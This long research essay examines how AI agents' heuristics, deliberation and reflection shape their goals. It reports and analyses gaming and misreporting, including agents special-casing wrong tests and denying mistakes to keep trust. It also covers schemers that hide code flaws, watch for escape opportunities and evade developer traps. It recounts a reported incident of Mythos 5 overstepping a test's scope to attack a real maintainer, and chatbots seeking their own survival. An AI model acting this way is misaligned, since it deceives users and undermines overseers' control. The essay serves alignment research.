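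People use critical thinking to select the principles, by asking which ones would do the most good if generally accepted. They also use it when two principles conflict, or when a case is so unusual that none of them fits. Hare warned against relying on it under pressure, because someone who wants to break a promise can usually find an argument that breaking it would leave everyone better off. A person with good principles will often do more good by keeping to them than by calculating.

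In Hare's account, people use critical thinking to choose intuitive principles that serve the wider aim. Training instead selects most of an agent's heuristics because they earn reward, so they serve the agent's wider goal only as far as the goal and the reward favour the same behaviour. An agent whose goal differs a lot from its reward would need to override its heuristics more often, and would lose reward each time it did.

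### Rats that keep pressing the lever

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed a rule for when an animal should plan and when it should follow habit. They wanted to explain well-known experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then put the rats off the food, for instance by making them ill after they ate it, and gave them the lever again, this time without delivering any food. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but those with long training kept pressing, even though they would refuse the food itself.

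In the model, two systems estimate how good each action is. A planner searches through the likely consequences, while a cache stores a single value for each action and adjusts it with experience. Each system also keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is, and the more certain one controls the action. With $\sigma^2$ for uncertainty, the planner is in charge when

$$\sigma^2_{\text{plan}} < \sigma^2_{\text{cache}}.$$

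The planner's estimates are more certain at first because it makes better use of a few experiences. Once it has learned that the lever delivers food, it can use this fact in every plan that involves the lever. The cache learns more slowly but keeps improving, while the planner's estimates never become perfectly certain because searching ahead introduces errors that grow with every step. The cache therefore takes over after enough training. The model also explains why rats stay sensitive to spoiled food in some tasks however long they train. One example is going to the food tray, which comes so shortly before the food that planning needs very little search.

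The overtrained rat still prefers some foods to others, but this preference no longer affects its lever pressing. The cached value of pressing has little uncertainty because it comes from thousands of earlier presses, all followed by good food. An agent that judges a heuristic by its past success will miss a change that its past didn't include. A coding agent that has only seen correct tests has the same problem when a test is wrong.

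### When thinking is worth its cost

Daw and colleagues compare uncertainties, but an agent also has to consider what a mistake would cost and what the thinking would cost. A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, is to deliberate when

$$p\,d > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the heuristic is wrong for the agent's goal, $d$ is the loss if it is, and $c$ is the cost of thinking. Suppose $d = 100$ and $c = 0.5$. If $p = 0.001$, the expected loss is 0.1 and the agent should follow the habit. If $p = 0.2$, the expected loss is 20 and it should think. The two are equal at $p = 0.005$.

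No agent can work out $p$ carefully at every step, since that would already be deliberation. It needs a quick cue, such as a test whose expected value looks odd, and so the override depends on another learned heuristic. Suppose the habit is wrong in 10 of 10,000 situations. The cue appears in 9 of those 10 and also, as a false alarm, in 36 of the other 9,990. When the cue appears, $p$ is 9/45, or 0.2. Without the cue, $p$ is about 0.0001. If thinking always finds the right action, the costs over 10,000 situations are:

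| Policy | Cost of thinking | Loss from wrong habits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never think | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always think | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Think when the cue appears | 22.5 | 100 | 122.5 |

The loss from the one missed signal is more than four times the combined loss from all 45 episodes of thinking. Catching it would be worth up to 200 more false alarms. But if the cue appeared in as many as 2,000 ordinary situations, $p$ given the cue would fall to about 0.0045, and the agent would do best to ignore it.

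Whether a heuristic fails in a given situation depends on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent has a habit of satisfying tests, and one of the tests is wrong. The habit fails if the agent's goal is to serve the user, but it still works if the goal is a high score. An agent seeking a high score would instead have reason to reconsider when it saw a sign that the grader checks more than the tests. Observing what makes an agent stop and reconsider is therefore one way to find out what goal it is pursuing.

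### Speed and ordinary behaviour

Time pressure in training favours heuristics, but it need not work against wider goals if an agent with a wider goal can use the same heuristics as an agent without one. In the example, the average penalty for thinking is 0.00225 per situation if the agent thinks only when the cue appears, compared with 0.5 if it thinks every time. Redwood Research's *How training-gamers might function (and win)* offers a model of how higher-level goals, explicit reasoning and learned heuristics fit together in capable agents. A training-gamer is an agent that works out what training rewards and does it deliberately. How such agents function matters because a training-gamer would be slow if it had to reason its way to every rewarded action, but would lose very little time if it knew when to rely on its habits.

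The same arrangement makes the goal hard to detect. An agent that never overrides its habits behaves exactly like one that has the same habits but no wider goal. Even the agent in the example overrides its habits in only 9 of 10,000 situations. Someone who watched 1,000 of its decisions would have a 41% chance of seeing no override, and would need to watch about 3,300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the goal and the habits never conflict in the observed situations, watching more of them would not reveal the goal.

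The agent's written reasoning may reveal more than its actions. The agent in the example deliberates 45 times but changes its action only nine times, and otherwise confirms its habit. But reasoning can also fail to show what the goal is. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, someone who had examined o3's reasoning from late in its reinforcement learning recalls that people commonly concluded the model just wanted reward on the episode and was therefore less worrying. The commenter thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is", since a schemer would also think about reward during training.

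### What scheming costs

Carlsmith considers the argument that training disfavours schemers because they have to do reasoning that other agents can skip. A schemer must work out from its long-term goal that it should do well in training, and must keep checking whether it is time to escape or take power. It may also undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and avoiding detection takes extra effort. Redwood Research likewise argues that fitness-seekers should be taken seriously partly because they don't need to do unnecessary instrumental reasoning.

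People who worry most about scheming tend to reply that the reasoning is easy. The agent only has to notice that it will achieve more of its goal if it avoids modification and gains power later. They add that a sophisticated agent will recognise a good opportunity and can refrain from sabotage if the risk is too high.

Carlsmith accepts this more readily for the decision to do well in training than for the search for opportunities. A closely supervised schemer has to look for opportunities while its overseers constantly set traps and control much of what it sees. If it waits too long, humans may learn to control AI, possibly with its help. If it spends too much thought on checking for opportunities, it does its assigned work less well and training penalises it. It also has to make up a story and keep it consistent, like a murderer inventing an alibi, while an innocent person can simply remember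 where they were. Carlsmith still thinks a schemer much more capable than its overseers might manage all this easily.

Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and needs ten of them to decide to do well in training. The decision then takes about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into earning reward. However, schemers may have simpler goals, which would take up less of the network's capacity, though representing a concept such as honesty probably takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of a very large network's parameters. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal. The calculation is admittedly hazy, and both effects may be too small to influence what training produces.

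The 0.1% estimate assumes that the schemer makes the decision again for every input. Carlsmith notes that the schemer could instead store the conclusion "do well in training", though it might have to check for opportunities repeatedly. If it went through the ten steps only when a cue appeared, in 45 of 10,000 inputs, the average would fall to 0.00045%. It would still have to check every input for the cue, but this could be as quick as applying any other heuristic. The time spent thinking is therefore a weak reason to expect no schemers.

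A false alarm is riskier for a schemer than for the agent in the illustration, which thinks briefly and then correctly returns to its habit. A schemer that mistakes a trap for a real opportunity and acts on it may lose everything. To avoid this, it has to demand very strong evidence, so it will also miss some real opportunities. Developers who set many convincing traps can make it more likely both to act on a trap and to miss a real opportunity.

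Another of Carlsmith's arguments, about skill rather than time, compares two equally intelligent people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks. The other does it for a large payment at the end, to spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first to stack better, because that person's tastes and instincts are all about bricks. An agent that cares directly about reward might outperform a schemer for the same reason, though Carlsmith calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight. The layered arrangement weakens it further, since someone who stacks bricks for money can also develop good instincts about bricks. But after enough years of practice, it is less clear that this person would still be thinking about paperclips.

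### Means that become ends

People sometimes come to value a means for its own sake. John Stuart Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1861) was money, which people first want for what it buys. Something similar could happen to a schemer during training. As long as doing well in training is the best way to achieve its long-term goal, it has no reason to do anything else. Reward then strengthens the processing that leads to good performance, but never the processing that would sacrifice performance for the goal.

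The unused processing may then fade. Updates that improve other behaviour can disturb it, because the network uses many of its parameters for several purposes. Some training procedures also shrink every parameter slightly at each update, which weakens processing that other updates don't reinforce. Carlsmith raises the possibility that training will preserve the conclusion "do well in training" but remove the goal that first led to it. A schemer would then become an agent that wants to do well in training for its own sake.

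Whether an override survives training depends partly on how fast unused connections weaken. To use invented rates, if each update shrank an unused connection by one part in 100,000, the connection would lose half its strength after about 69,000 updates. At one part in 10 million, this would take 6.9 million updates, and the override might easily outlast training. An override may also share most of its parts with processing that the agent uses regularly, such as its general ability to pursue a goal, and training would maintain those parts.

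Unused behaviour can survive a good deal of training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, often failed to remove the second behaviour. It lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained those models to act without writing this reasoning out. However, the researchers built in the conditional behaviour deliberately, and a model that follows a cue to insert flaws doesn't need to work out from a long-term goal when to do it. The result therefore shows that an override can persist, but not that a goal behind one would.

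Decay could remove good overrides too. Suppose the coding agent does care about users and passes tests because this normally serves them. If every test in training is correct, it never has to choose between passing tests and serving users, and it may become less willing to question a test. Eventually it might just want tests to pass. Including occasional wrong tests in training, and rewarding the agent for reporting them, would give it a reason to keep using the override.

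Bernard Williams made a related objection to Hare in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Someone disposed to tell the truth sees truthfulness as important in itself, and so cannot comfortably treat it as only a means to good results. On this view, Hare's two levels of thinking are hard to keep separate in one mind, at least when the habits come with convictions. A heuristic in a network may come with no conviction. In that case Williams's objection doesn't apply, and the only remaining threat to the arrangement is the gradual loss of the goal.

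### The useless key

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door from their grid, the agent still picked up the key, which was now useless, in 17% of runs. They suggest that the model doesn't reliably suppress its association between keys and progress in favour of the goal in the prompt, but they did not test this.

In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed over a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a conflict than the 17%, even though the figure is higher. An agent with no interest in keys would still take that route some of the time, perhaps half the time if it had no preference between the two. It might also prefer one direction for other reasons, as the same model seems to in Okcu and colleagues' work on the belief–action gap. And because the routes were equally short, taking the key didn't conflict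 with the goal, so the key may only have settled a tie. The agent did reach the goal slightly less often with the key present than in identical grids without it (71.4% against 75.5%).

The 17% comes from the layout where the key could draw the agent off its best route. By the illustrative rule, such a small detour may not be worth much thought, since the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. But this agent reasoned in writing before every move anyway, and it either didn't question the key or questioned it and still took the detour. The system prompt also explained what keys and doors were for, so the agent may have inferred that a key on the grid was probably useful. In that case, it was pursuing the goal with a mistaken belief.

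### When the target was real

A more serious conflict occurred in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, while describing the maintainer as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

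In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case in a simulator with no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated, and added 0 to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Some copies of the model then continued the task for up to 50 turns, while others answered direct questions about it.

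Once the researchers had added about four statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the statements did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, the model prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25.

The model may have carried on with the next step of its plan out of habit, without asking whether the new facts mattered. The direct question would then have prompted it to consider them. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, the models considered harm to real people or systems in their reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. The effect of the explicit ban also fits this explanation, because with a ban the model doesn't have to infer from the maintainer being real that it should stop.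 However, the researchers added the ban to the 16 statements, so its effect on its own is unknown.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. They think the model's reasoning leaned towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task, which is the danger Hare saw in critical thinking under pressure. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked about the maintainer, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited as evidence, in 90% of its answers, a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task.

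The model's training may also have generalised differently to the two situations. It could have learned to judge harm correctly when answering a question without learning to act on that judgement during a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this plausible but say they lack the training details needed to test it. The difference between what models say and what they do also depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the difference remained clear in three models, including Mythos 5, and was slight or absent in four others.

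Finally, the model may have correctly suspected that the replay was a simulation. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, however, Mythos 5 rarely stated that its tools were returning invented results, and it described outside services as real more often than as simulated, so this suspicion probably does not explain most of its behaviour there. In four separate incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude had a better reason to believe it was in a simulation, because it had been told that it was in one without internet access. A misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the internet.

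The larger set gives some evidence about what makes these models change course. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 0% to 32% for seven other models. When Mythos 5 did not carry out an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. Some other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have stopped more readily when it saw signs that a plan wouldn't work than when it saw signs that the plan would hurt someone. An agent whose goal was to complete the task would show this pattern. However, the comparison relies on the models' written reasoning, and several of the better-behaved models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs.

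If Mythos 5's goal was to complete the task, the incident may be a case of a goal overriding a learned heuristic rather than failing to override one. Like most assistants, Mythos 5 presumably had some learned reluctance to attack real people. It may have reasoned its way past that reluctance in order to complete the task, using the claim that the maintainer was simulated as an excuse. The two readings suggest opposite remedies. An agent stuck in a habit needs to think about harm more often, while an agent that reasons its way past a good habit needs that habit to be more resistant to reasoning.

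## What happens when an agent reasons about its own goals

An agent that uses reasoning to override a habit and finish a task still takes the task's goal as given. It can also ask what its goal is. When one of its tests is wrong, the coding agent may ask how to make the test pass, and then whether the user wants passing tests or a correct function. Both questions are part of doing the job well. If it goes on to ask why it does what users want at all, it won't find the answer in the codebase. It has to infer the answer from its own behaviour and whatever it knows about its training.

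Reflection, in which an agent reasons about its own goals, could change the agent's values without further training. For example, an agent might conclude that its real purpose is to keep users happy, and plan accordingly. Even if that conclusion was false when the agent reached it, it now describes what the agent does.

### How a planner could learn from its own habits

In *Value Formation*, the researcher Thane Ruthenis describes this process step by step. At first, the agent has only learned heuristics, each with a strength that helps determine which wins when two conflict. Together the heuristics do much better than chance, but they can't cover every situation, so training adds a general planner that can work towards any target.

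The planner then needs a target. Ruthenis gives two reasons why training wouldn't simply make reward that target. First, the agent may have no concept of what training rewards, much as Stone Age people knew nothing about genes. Second, a planner that ignored the heuristics would lose the information they contain. Each heuristic is in effect a record that a certain action in a certain situation tended to go with reward, but the agent has only the tendency to act that way, not a fact it can look up. Training works by small improvements, so it would not discard that much working knowledge at once.

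The agent's planner infers the outcome that each heuristic seems to serve by observing how the heuristics behave. It notes when each one becomes active, which ones are active together, and what happens when the agent follows them. It can also imagine situations and note which heuristics they activate. An agent with many heuristics for good chess moves would conclude that they serve winning at chess, regardless of why training rewarded winning.

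Once an agent knows what outcome a learned reaction serves, it can find other ways to reach that outcome. Ruthenis gives the example of someone camping in a forest who becomes alert when they hear crunching at night. If they realise that this reaction protects them from ambush, they can also watch for movement in the grass, avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall, and teach their children what to listen for.

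The agent then uses the inferred goals to infer broader ones. If two of them together keep some third thing steady, the agent may decide that this third thing is their purpose, pursue it directly, and stop caring about the first two. Ruthenis describes a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows, decided that what he really valued was status, and could then swap both for yachts and champagne without hesitation. If the agent can't find a common purpose for two goals, it keeps both and trades them off against each other.

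The goal an agent ends up with depends on the order in which it combines its existing goals. A person might like looking at spiders, like reading about them, and panic when one is near, all equally strongly. In a country with few spiders, the first two feelings merge into a general liking for spiders. If the person then moves somewhere full of them, this liking may suppress the fear, or become a liking for spiders at a distance. Someone who had felt all three from the start might have decided that spiders are neat but too frightening. Ruthenis suggests that a model whose weights stay fixed may be less sensitive to order, because it can go back to its unchanged original heuristics, undo a mistaken merger and try again. Even then, its final goal would be a summary of heuristics that only approximate what training rewarded.

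### Why would the heuristics lose control?

In this account, the planner gradually takes over from the heuristics. A commenter on the essay saw no reason to expect this, since the heuristics might keep using the planner as a tool. The more general ones might direct it, even when it analyzes the other heuristics.

Ruthenis answers that a planner aimed at reward could produce whatever heuristics suited its surroundings and replace them when the surroundings changed. Given time to adapt, it would earn at least as much reward as any fixed set of heuristics. Training can't build such a planner directly, because no series of small improvements leads to it. But training can get close by giving the planner a drive to work out what the agent's heuristics are for and pursue that purpose.

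This explains why such a drive would be useful, but not why training would produce it or make it strong enough to override the heuristics. The argument for wrapper-minds has a similar gap. An agent can understand a habit without gaining control over it, as when someone who knows why they jump at noises still jumps. Ruthenis later decided that the special drive was plausible but unnecessary, and proposed a simpler explanation in an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

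### When a broad value replaces narrow ones

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent might come to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. A new theory in physics has to fit the data, but a new value has to fit the values the agent already holds, a requirement Ngo calls conservatism. Ngo expects agents to trade off conservatism against simplicity. Utilitarians, for example, give simplicity a lot of weight, starting with much the same moral intuitions as other people but ending up caring mainly about total welfare.

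The agent may lose its narrow values in this process. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake, then became a utilitarian, might decide that honesty matters only for its effects and start lying whenever it helps. An AI that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might combine the two into a goal of gaining influence over people. Ngo also gives benign examples, such as an AI that combines obedience and human morality into doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. A harmful change could be invisible at first, because an AI that values honesty only as a means to influence will stay honest as long as honesty is the best way to gain it.

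Training alone could systematise an agent's values, making them simpler and broader, because networks tend to learn simple functions. Or the agent could reason about which values best summarise its current ones, and later training could build its conclusion into the network. Ngo doesn't expect every agent to end up with one very simple goal. People rarely try to systematise their taste in food, and AIs may systematise less than people do, because brains are much more limited in size and data. An agent would also hesitate to adopt a value that seemed alien to its existing ones. Values can also become narrower. An agent that wants resources, but trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, may end up wanting only money.

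In the comments on *Value systematization*, Ruthenis asks why an agent would exchange its values for a simple principle that generates them. An agent that values three things and finds such a principle still values the three things, not the principle. It might use the principle as a shortcut for large-scale planning, but it would keep checking the results against what it cares about. An agent that cared only about Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy, but only for their sake. Ruthenis grants that people often come to value the shortcut itself, but says that an ideal agent would not.

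Ngo replies that narrow values are often too vague to settle what to do. Two rules may conflict, or it may be unclear what counts as lying. He argues that a capable agent will notice and correct the parts of its thinking that don't make sense, and that a broader value gives it a way to do so. Ruthenis responds that people with conflicting rules still choose, by following the one that matters more to them. Another commenter suggests that an agent could add an exception for each conflict, as chess experts seem to do when their rules become finer and less explicit with practice.

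Ngo's reply gives an agent a reason to reflect on hard cases, but not to reconsider easy ones. Suppose the coding agent is unsure whether leaving a slow function out of its summary would deceive the user. It needs to decide how to treat omissions, but it can do that and still object to outright lies. Its honesty is at risk only if it then applies the broader value to cases its old values had already settled.

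### Inventing reasons for existing habits

Ruthenis's planner tries to discover what its heuristics are for. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people often construct an answer instead. After acting, they invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, then adopt them. For example, an infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If it explains this to itself by supposing that heights are dangerous, it gains a true belief that it can use elsewhere. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". The belief did not cause the action, but natural selection had shaped the instinct around a real danger.

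Customs can carry information in the same way. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic, though people there don't know precisely why it is harmful. A mother who infers from the taboo that the seafood is dangerous can also keep it away from her baby and from sick people. She will be wrong about the few harmless species the taboo covers.

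Invented reasons can affect later choices. In one experiment that Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into believing that they had subliminally chosen between Thailand and Greece for a holiday. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. In other experiments, people who had chosen one of two similarly attractive objects were more likely to choose it again.

If AI agents do something similar, an agent may have no definite goal until it answers the question "What is my goal?" Its heuristics may not serve any single goal, but once it adopts one and plans from it, that becomes its goal.

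How good the goal is depends on what shaped the habits. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a commentary on Cushman's article, objects that there is little reason to expect rationalization to be right on average, because it is unlikely to help in many important domains. An AI's heuristics reflect what earned reward in training, which may not be what people wanted. If an agent was rewarded for writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, and it looks for a reason why it does this, it may conclude that users care more about passing tests than about correct functions. It could then apply this false belief to very different kinds of tasks.

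### Three goals that fit the same honest habits

Suppose the coding agent has three honest habits. It reports tests that still fail, says which parts of its work it hasn't checked, and tells the user when it finds a mistake in its earlier work. The goal "never deceive" would explain all three. So would "keep the user's trust", because users who discovered a hidden mistake would trust the agent less. "Avoid being marked down" would also explain them if graders in training usually caught concealment and penalised it.

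The goals lead to different behaviour in cases like these, where admitting a mistake would cost the agent some of the user's trust:

| Case | Never deceive | Keep the user's trust | Avoid being marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks whether anything went wrong, and nobody could ever find the mistake | Admits it | Denies it | Has no reason to admit it |
| The user asks the same question, and a grader who penalises lies can see the mistake but the user can't | Admits it | Denies it | Admits it |
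| A grader penalises reports of wrong tests, and the user would later notice a special case | Reports the test | Reports the test | Adds the special case and says nothing |

All three goals predict the habits equally well, so the habits give the agent no reason to favour any of them. If the agent starts out assigning a 60% probability to its goal being never to deceive, 30% to its being to keep trust and 10% to its being to avoid low marks, those probabilities should stay the same however long it thinks about the three habits.

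A single further observation can change the answer. Suppose the agent recalls denying a mistake that nobody could have found, and judges that it would have done this 5% of the time if its goal were never to deceive and 60% of the time if its goal were either of the other two. The probabilities become 11% for never deceiving, 67% for keeping trust and 22% for avoiding low marks. If the agent now adopts "keep the user's trust" as its goal, it will deny the next such mistake too. If it counts that denial as new evidence, the probability of "never deceive" falls to 1%. But the second denial resulted from the agent's own conclusion, so it isn't evidence of what goal the agent had before. An agent that doesn't keep track of which actions resulted from its own conclusions could become more confident in a goal just because it had adopted it.

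The habits fit all three goals, so the agent's starting probabilities matter a lot. These could come from its training documents. An agent trained on documents that explain why honesty matters would presumably lean towards "never deceive", just as the models in the cheese experiment leaned towards whichever value their documents described.

How widely a goal applies may also matter. "Avoid being marked down" gives little guidance once nobody is marking, and Ngo expects agents that reflect to move away from goals like this towards ones that apply everywhere. The researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that an agent could instead care about the score it would get if the current episode were used in training. Ngo thinks this condition is too unclear in many cases to guide an agent for long.

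Finally, some heuristics act on reflection itself. The coding agent might have a strong aversion to any line of thought that ends in permission to lie. It could then keep honesty as a rule rather than merge it into a broader goal, accepting that its values would be less unified. Ruthenis thinks heuristics of this kind have an advantage over others in shaping the final goal. Such an aversion could be valuable to a developer who wants an honest agent, because it would protect honesty even if the agent drew the wrong conclusion about what its honest habits were for.

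### Will language-model agents examine their goals?

The researcher Seth Herd argues that capable language-model agents will examine their goals because this is part of doing long tasks well. Herd imagines an agent that can work through long projects, remembers some of its conclusions, and behaves well at first, with no hidden goal. To do its work, it has to keep checking that each subgoal serves the larger one. It treats the user's request as its highest goal only because its developers trained it to. An agent used to asking what a goal is for could easily ask the same about the request.

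An agent that tries to work out what its goals are would not find a clear answer, because its highest goals are implicit in its weights and neither it nor its developers can state them precisely. Misunderstanding a goal makes it harder to achieve, so the agent has a reason to look more closely. An agent with several open-ended goals also can't pursue them all at full effort. Once it notices this, it has a reason to rank them and to make sure its future self keeps to the ranking, which could make its conclusions about its goals last.

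Herd expects that these conclusions may differ from what developers intended, because an agent that reflects considers situations it didn't train on. In CoinRun, researchers revealed the agent's unintended goal by moving the coin. An agent can imagine a similar change in its situation by asking how its values would apply if it ran the world. It may then act on an interpretation of its values that no test had revealed.

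Herd says that clarifying a goal would help an agent achieve it, but changing the goal would not. An agent that has to fetch coffee, for example, won't do so if it talks itself into wanting something else. However, an agent that sets out only to clarify its goal may end up interpreting it quite differently.

One commenter points out that an agent can reason about a goal without being able to drop it. People still get thirsty even if they question whether they want to. Developers have also trained models heavily to follow instructions. Herd replies that hunger strikers still feel hunger but refuse food because they act on a goal they adopted by reasoning.

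Training also penalises agents that abandon a task halfway. Herd thinks this pressure will be barely sufficient, because it fades once the agent stops switching goals in training, so a stronger reason to reflect could overcome its effect after release. The same training rewards agents for interpreting requests intelligently, so developers would have to discourage one kind of reasoning about goals while encouraging a very similar kind. Herd thinks monitoring the chain of thought could delay the problem, but probably not prevent it indefinitely.

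A well-behaved agent might also reflect and choose good goals, just as a kind ten-year-old usually becomes a kind adult. Herd doubts this, because people have social instincts that keep working while they reason, and language models lack them. But learned heuristics steer a model's reasoning about other subjects, and would presumably steer its reasoning about its goals too. A model with habits of careful ethical reasoning, such as those that Kutasov and colleagues trained into Claude, could apply them to its own goals, though nobody knows whether such habits would hold up in situations so unlike those in training.

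Herd is much more confident that agents will reflect on their goals than about what they will conclude, and thinks an agent might decide that it has no highest goal and doesn't need one.

### Changes that reward does not select

If reflection can change an agent's goals, a theory that explains those goals by which behaviour earns reward will miss part of their cause. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* criticises the model on these grounds, and expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. Mallen, who proposed the model with Shlegeris, has since agreed that it leaves out reflection and deliberation, and has written that these might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Mallen still considers the model quite predictive in the short to medium term.

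In the example of the three honest habits, all three goals earned full reward in training, so reward couldn't favor one over the others. If the agent settles on one by reflecting after its release, the choice may have little to do with reward. Reward has some influence if the agent reflects during training, because an agent that decides to lie will lose reward when a grader catches it.

Shared memory could spread a conclusion from one copy of an agent to others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses an AI whose copies can all read and add to a shared store of notes. Notes that influence many copies may persist for reasons other than reward, much as ideas spread through human culture. As an invented example, suppose one run in 1,000 concludes that its purpose is to keep users' trust. Without shared memory, this affects 0.1% of runs. If each run that reaches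 the conclusion writes it down, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of the first 5,000 runs will leave the note for all later runs to read. Later runs may not believe it, and developers may delete it, but even a rare conclusion could have a large effect.

Some people worry that this process would favour schemers, because agents with long-term goals have the most reason to influence the goals of later copies. Mallen expects cultural processes to matter more as AIs gain better memory and communication, and notes that models still tend to accumulate errors over very long contexts instead of correcting them.

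### Experiments on models that deliberate about values

Researchers could test whether reflection changes an agent's values by recording a model's choices, having it deliberate about its values, and then recording its choices in new tasks. A comparison group would deliberate about something else for the same length of time. There is little evidence of this kind, and the most relevant recent experiments measure something narrower.

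Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, gave four models dilemmas in which a user needed advice. The models first rated whether the advice should encourage or discourage each of ten values, such as security and achievement. They then advised the user, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning. A separate language model judged which values the advice supported. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between the ratings and the advice, and random labels score about 0.3, the results on 500 dilemmas were:

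| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the advice match the stated values slightly less in three models and slightly more in one. In its reasoning, GPT-4o often brought up values such as power and achievement that it then left out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues see this as reasoning that looks principled but doesn't guide the action. However, a good adviser may also consider something and rightly leave it out. The score can't distinguish a model that failed to act on its values from one that changed its mind, because the researchers didn't ask for new ratings after the reasoning. They also scored each answer separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether deliberation has any lasting effect.

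The researchers then tried to improve the match with an automated auditor. Rewriting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning that led to it. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the auditor detected values with the same method the researchers used for scoring, and rewriting the advice directly changes the scored text.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) examines whether naming the values at stake changes a model's decision. Models chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, then chose again with the values behind each action spelled out. Consistency generally improved with alignment training, except in one small Llama model, and larger models were usually more consistent. This suggests that pointing out the values may have less effect on larger models and those with more alignment training. But the models didn't have to question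 those values or decide which ones they endorsed.

There are also anecdotes about models that reason more directly about themselves. Herd had one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1 about its goals. With a lot of prodding, it produced many of Herd's arguments and suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Herd also points to versions of GPT-4o that, after users asked them about themselves, claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. Some asked users to post text online that would bring out the same character in other conversations, which fitted their stated goal of surviving. But they may have been playing a role that the users had suggested, and they had not been reasoning specifically about their goals.

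A model may clearly announce a new goal after reflecting but not act on it in its work. Similarly, the model that Baines and colleagues trained on conflicting examples endorsed a charter but mostly ignored it.

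## How well an agent's values can be predicted

A forecaster who can't rely on what an agent says it values could instead use the agent's past choices or how its developers trained it. Only information about training is available before the agent exists, when developers can still change their plans.

### Predicting values from training

The most complete attempt to predict preferences from training uses very small agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching its target and -0.1 for every other move. The 12 possible targets combined three colours with four shapes. Every agent trained on one target for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second target for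 another 3 million. In some cases the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

To measure preferences, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a shape that no agent had trained on.

Training an agent to reach red crosses doesn't determine how it will choose between a green ring and a black plus, but each agent's choices mostly fitted a single ranking. The researchers used the choices in three quarters of the pairings to score the objects, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairings, excluding near ties.

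The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than colour, as is often the case for image networks of this type. But the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues, which learned an unintended goal, followed colour. After training on a yellow line, they preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Which feature an agent learns to follow evidently depends on details of the images or the training, so a forecaster can't assume it will always be shape.

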